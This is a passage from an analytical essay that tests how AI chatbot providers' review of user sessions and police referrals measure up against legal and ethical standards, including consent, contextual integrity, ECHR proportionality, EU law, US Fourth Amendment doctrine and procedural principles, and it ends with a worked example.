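Anyone judging a monitoring regime has to look at its rules as well as its results, since surveys don't show how much writing people give up because a provider may read it, and referral counts don't show how many attacks anyone prevented. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several tests for such rules, but mostly with governments, employers or social networks in mind.

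### What a user agrees to

Terms of service establish a contract. If the terms say that staff may review chats and a user clicks "accept", the company can fairly say that reviewing that user's chats broke no promise. Regulators and customers can also hold the company to the terms it published.

Clicking to accept terms is much weaker as permission to read intimate writing. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, reports an experiment in which 543 people joined an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes around half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed both this clause and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

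Even a user who reads all the terms can consent only for themselves. A story about their divorce also exposes their former spouse, who never accepted those terms.

Consent is a good test for reading chats to improve a model, because a provider can ask each user and do without those who refuse. It is a poor test for safety review, because someone planning a murder would refuse, and a review that depended on real consent would miss the people it is meant to find. A provider needs a different justification for reading those people's sessions.

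Under the GDPR, a company can process data with the user's consent, which has to be specific, informed and freely given, or for a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's interests. Information about a person's sex life has extra protection, and processing it generally requires explicit consent or one of a few other grounds. A lawyer could argue either way about whether an invented sex scene reveals anything about its author's sex life.

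### Where the story was supposed to go

In 2004, the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a test that depends less on consent. Under her theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A patient tells a doctor about an illness and expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, the type of information, and the conditions on which it moves. If a new practice changes one of these in a way that breaks an established norm, there is a presumption against it unless its defenders can show that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did.

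In the AI Dungeon leak of 2021, a story that a player had sent to the game for a model to continue reached a stranger who was paid to label text. The text stayed the same, but the recipient and the conditions of sharing changed. Writers usually choose who first reads their drafts, so this flow of information broke a familiar norm.

OpenAI could argue that the labels would improve its filter and so spare other players from false flags. That benefit is real, but it doesn't overcome the presumption, because the company could have got much of it from published stories, invented examples or players who volunteered. A stranger could have read the same story without breaking the norm if the players had volunteered.

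Referring a clear threat to the police is easier to defend on this test because people already accept that a therapist may break a confidence to save a life.

Nissenbaum's theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norm. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a diary and one who thinks of it as a customer service line will expect different readers. Norms can also shift because companies ignore them. If every provider read chats for ten years, users might come to expect it. Her second step helps in that case, since a practice can be normal and still be bad for the people who write.

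### Necessity and proportion

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a stricter test for governments that interfere with private life or correspondence. The interference must have a basis in law that people can find and understand, pursue a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and be necessary in a democratic society. "Necessary" means, roughly, that the interference does not go much further than the aim requires and that the law contains safeguards against abuse. Judges look at how long the authorities keep data, who can see it and when they destroy it.

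In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to encrypted messages. Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all communications for six months and to help the security services decrypt them. In 2017, the security service ordered Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt six suspects' messages. Telegram answered that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone, and a Moscow court fined it. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the European Court.

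The judges accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, including fighting terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children, but still found a violation. The storage covered every user "even in the absence of a reasonable suspicion", and the security services could access the stored messages directly, without showing the company a judge's authorisation. The duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it would also put at risk people who posed no threat.

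*Podchasov* concerned a duty imposed by a state, so it doesn't directly govern a company that scans chats voluntarily. But governments must also protect people's privacy from private companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the same court ruled against Romania because Romania's courts had not properly protected an employee whose employer read his private messages. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it, whether a milder method would have worked, what consequences the employee faced and what safeguards he had. These factors fit a chatbot provider well, although employees depend on their employers more than most writers depend on an app.

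A scan for planned violence clearly has a legitimate aim. It is harder to show that reading a session achieves something that a refusal, a question from the model or a warning would not. A provider could show this easily in Darren Zhou's case, because none of those steps would have alerted the woman he was threatening. It would struggle to show it for a revenge story with no real names. *Podchasov* also suggests that scanning everyone is less serious if the software keeps nothing from harmless sessions, since much of the court's criticism concerned what Russia stored and who could access it.

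### The EU's ban on general monitoring

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bars governments from imposing a general duty on those companies to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity (Article 8, reproduced in *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*). The act's introductory text, in Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, adds that companies should not face such a duty in practice either, but allows orders to monitor in a specific case. An EU country that copied New York's requirement to detect suicidal talk on companion apps might therefore break the act, if those apps count as intermediaries.

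The ban limits governments but leaves companies free to scan voluntarily. It is also unclear how far the act applies to a private session with a model. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this brings risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers from January 2027, but that the status of the chat function remains open. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the designation leaves conversations largely uncovered. A novelist who asks ChatGPT to search for the history of a poison is probably using the regulated part of the service, but may not be when the model writes the murder scene.

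Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the custom versions of the chatbot they build. A hosting service has to give reasons when it suspends an account for breaking its rules. It must also tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If they are right, European writers would gain a right to an explanation when their accounts are suspended, and OpenAI would be legally required to make some of the referrals it now makes voluntarily.

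The argument that a provider counts as a host is stronger for a manuscript that a user pastes in than for the model's replies. Lawmakers designed the hosting category for companies that store other people's material, but the model itself writes half of a role-play.

### Do the message-scanning rules reach AI chats?

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so a messaging company needs an exemption before it can scan them for child sexual abuse. The previous exemption expired on April 3, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) restored it in July, and it runs until April 2028. The exemption does not require companies to scan, and it does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

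These rules probably don't cover a private session with a model. They apply to interpersonal communications services, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines as services for exchanging information "between a finite number of persons", in which the participants choose the recipients. A group chat in which several friends role-play with a model fits this definition better than a session between one person and a program.

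If that reading is right, the provider doesn't need the exemption, and the user doesn't get the safeguards that come with it. Some of them are stricter than current practice for chatbots:

- **Reading text.** Software that scans text may look for patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to work out what the messages are about. A reasoning model that judges whether a murder scene is fiction would plainly fail this condition.
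- **Human confirmation.** A person must confirm newly found abuse material, or an apparent attempt to groom a child, before the company reports it.
- **Storage.** The company must delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months. Anthropic may keep the text of flagged chats for up to two years.
- **Errors.** The company must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology it uses.

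The first condition would be a mistake for fiction, because software that can't understand a story can't distinguish a fictional threat from a real one, so it would send more harmless sessions to human reviewers. The other three conditions would suit a chatbot provider well.

A permanent law could change the position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June note on the state of the talks, describes a compromise under which hosting services could also search private content voluntarily. The compromise would cover ChatGPT if it is a hosting service. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth round of political talks, in September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats.

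EU governments and the European Parliament had still not agreed on the scope of voluntary scanning by December 1, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known and new child sexual abuse images and for grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. The next round of negotiations is due on December 8.

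### Who must be told

The GDPR applies to AI chats regardless of what the message-scanning rules cover. A company that collects personal data has to tell people who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient will. The EU's Court of Justice considered this duty in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency had passed coded comments from bank shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, and argued that Deloitte couldn't identify anyone from them. As Constantin explains, the court held that the duty applies when the company collects the data and depends on what the company itself knows, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

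OpenAI can't rely on hiding usernames from the Project Lily contractors, who read chats to rate the model's replies. It has to tell European users in advance that outsiders may read their chats. When 404 Media asked where it did so, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. It is up to regulators to decide whether a help page is enough, but the page doesn't inform users who never open it.

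European users can also ask afterwards who received their data. The Court of Justice has held that they can usually demand the names of the organisations, but not normally the names of a company's own employees. A writer could therefore find out which labelling firm had received a story, but probably not which employee had read it.

### The file that no employee has opened

Because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, a private company in the United States can search its customers' files without a warrant and give the police what it finds. Under the private search doctrine, the police can then look at whatever the company has looked at, because they learn nothing new. They generally need a warrant to look further.

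Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's system matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images. Google staff had previously viewed identical images, but nobody at Google or NCMEC opened his attachments. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that he had needed one. The Second Circuit took the same view in 2024.

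The Fourth Circuit agreed in March 2026. According to *Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split* (2026), the defendant knew that Google might look at his files, but that didn't mean he expected the government to. Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reported that the judges compared a private cloud account to a filing cabinet. Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* notes that the court still declined to exclude the later evidence, and his conviction stood.

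The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled the opposite way, reasoning that matching a file's fingerprint is almost perfectly accurate, so an officer who opens the file learns nothing the match had not already shown. The Eleventh Circuit has since also treated a match as a private search, according to *CA11*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog.

Software can't match a newly written story this way. An officer who opened a text that a classifier had flagged would learn a great deal, including whether it was a story at all. Even the reasoning of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits therefore supports requiring a warrant. But once an employee has read a chapter, the police can probably read that chapter without a warrant.

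Human review protects writers by catching some of the classifier's mistakes before they reach the police, but it also removes the need for a judge's approval. A provider could keep most of the benefit of review by giving the police only the user's name and a short description of the danger, and leaving them to get a warrant for the text. Police can already act without a warrant when someone's life is in immediate danger, so this would cause little delay in those cases. However, a short description could mislead the police, especially if it left out that the threats came from a character.

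The same problem affects proposals to make providers report more crimes. A bill called the Cooper Davis Act would require companies to report drug crimes to the government and forbid them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of those crimes. Park (2025) argues in a *Columbia Law Review* note that the bill would push companies into large automated searches for crimes that depend heavily on context. A law requiring reports of violent threats would have the same effect, and companies would find fiction harder to judge than most drug deals.

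OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company. Except in an emergency, the company requires Irish police to have an order authorised by a judge before it hands over data.

### A legal privilege for chats

In June 2025, Sam Altman suggested a different protection, an "AI privilege", writing that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court. American judges have traditionally granted one when a relationship depends on confidentiality, society wants to encourage that relationship, and disclosure would do more harm than good.

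Current law gives private creative sessions little protection. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York refused to protect documents that Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had prepared with Claude while planning his defence. Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. A writer whose provider reserves the right to review and refer sessions would also struggle to claim confidentiality.

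Supporters of a legal privilege for private sessions with AI models can cite the 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce in the New York Times lawsuit. A person who role-plays an argument with an abusive parent may also need as much privacy as a patient in therapy.

The case against a broad privilege is stronger. Lawyers and doctors have professional duties and can lose their licences, but a model has neither. A privilege would also protect the companies. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge rely on the attacker's chats to show what ChatGPT told her, and a badly written rule could keep that evidence from them. Any privilege should at least belong to the user, so that a provider couldn't claim it to hide its product's behaviour. It would still be unclear who controls the privilege after the user dies.

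An evidentiary privilege would keep a story written in a private session out of a custody hearing, but it would not stop the provider or its contractors from reading it.

California has a narrower rule that fits fiction better. Since 2023, judges there have had to treat creative work as weak evidence that its author did what it describes, unless the work was written close to the time of the crime, closely resembles the crime or includes details about it that the public didn't know. Courts can still consider a relevant story, but prosecutors have a harder time treating a narrator's confession as the author's. The rule applies only to criminal cases, and extending it to family courts would help more writers than a privilege that Congress may never pass.

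### Notice, reasons and appeal

The Santa Clara Principles are the best-known procedural standard for companies that moderate content. Civil society groups and academics drew them up in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. They ask companies to publish figures on their enforcement, to notify users of a decision and explain which rule they broke, and to let users appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. The 2021 version also asks companies to tell users when a government was involved, and encourages them to publish data on accuracy and let outsiders audit their systems.

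The principles mainly concern posts and accounts. Private sessions need a further rule, because an employee can read a story, find nothing wrong and close the file without making any decision that the user could appeal. The provider should still send the user a short message saying that a member of staff read part of the session, on what date and why, so that the user can decide whether to keep using the service. Some people would find the message upsetting, but it would tell them about something that had really happened.

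Telling a user about a police referral straight away could endanger a victim or lead the user to destroy evidence, so the provider can delay notice. According to the Council's note, EU negotiators have provisionally agreed on a six-month wait before telling users about a report of suspected child abuse. Limiting the delay for referrals in a similar way would give the police time to investigate while still letting the user eventually learn about the referral.

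Audits can also reduce privacy, because auditors must read some fiction to check whether reviewers recognise it. They could use stories written for the audit, plus real sessions from users who agreed to help. They could also follow up referrals with the police to find mistakes that a transcript can't show. Providers should publish separate error rates for fiction, since the overall rate could be low even if a classifier flags half of all horror stories.

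### The tests applied to one regime

Suppose a provider scans every session, and its staff read the one in 10,000 that scores highest for danger. They refer a user to the police if they find an imminent danger to someone's life. The terms of service mention scanning and human review, and once a year the provider publishes only the number of sessions reviewed and the number of users referred.

If staff read one in 10,000 sessions and there are 50 million sessions a day, they would read 5,000 a day, or about 1.8 million a year. If they chose at random, a person who wrote one session a day for three years would have about a 10% chance of having at least one read. But they don't choose at random, so someone who writes only gardening comedies will probably never have a session read, while a horror writer might have one read every month.

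| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Fails | Most users won't have read the terms |
| Contextual integrity | Undecided | Referring a real threat fits existing norms; reading a novel that merely scored high does not |
| Legitimate aim | Passes | The company is trying to save lives |
| Necessity | Undecided | The company hasn't shown that milder steps would fail |
| Proportion | Undecided | The totals don't show how often reading finds a real danger |
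| EU ban on general monitoring | Passes | No government ordered the scan |
| EU duty to inform | Undecided | The terms must also cover outside contractors and the police as recipients |
| Limits on state power | Undecided | The police see only what staff have read, but probably need no warrant for it |
| Procedure | Fails | Users get no notice, reasons or appeal, and outsiders get no error rates |

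Failing the consent test matters less than failing the procedural test, because safety review can't depend on consent. The company could fix its procedure and still read just as many sessions.

The "imminent" threshold protects novelists, since few invented murders have a real victim and a date. But OpenAI used a similar threshold when it decided not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so the regime could involve reading 1.8 million sessions a year and still fail to report a user who goes on to attack people.

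Better figures could settle whether the monitoring is proportionate, because totals of sessions reviewed and users referred don't show how many of those users were dangerous. For example, the company might report 1.8 million sessions reviewed and 800 users referred. If 600 of those users were about to hurt somebody, staff read 3,000 sessions for each dangerous person they found, and many people would accept that. But if only eight were, staff read 225,000 sessions for each one.
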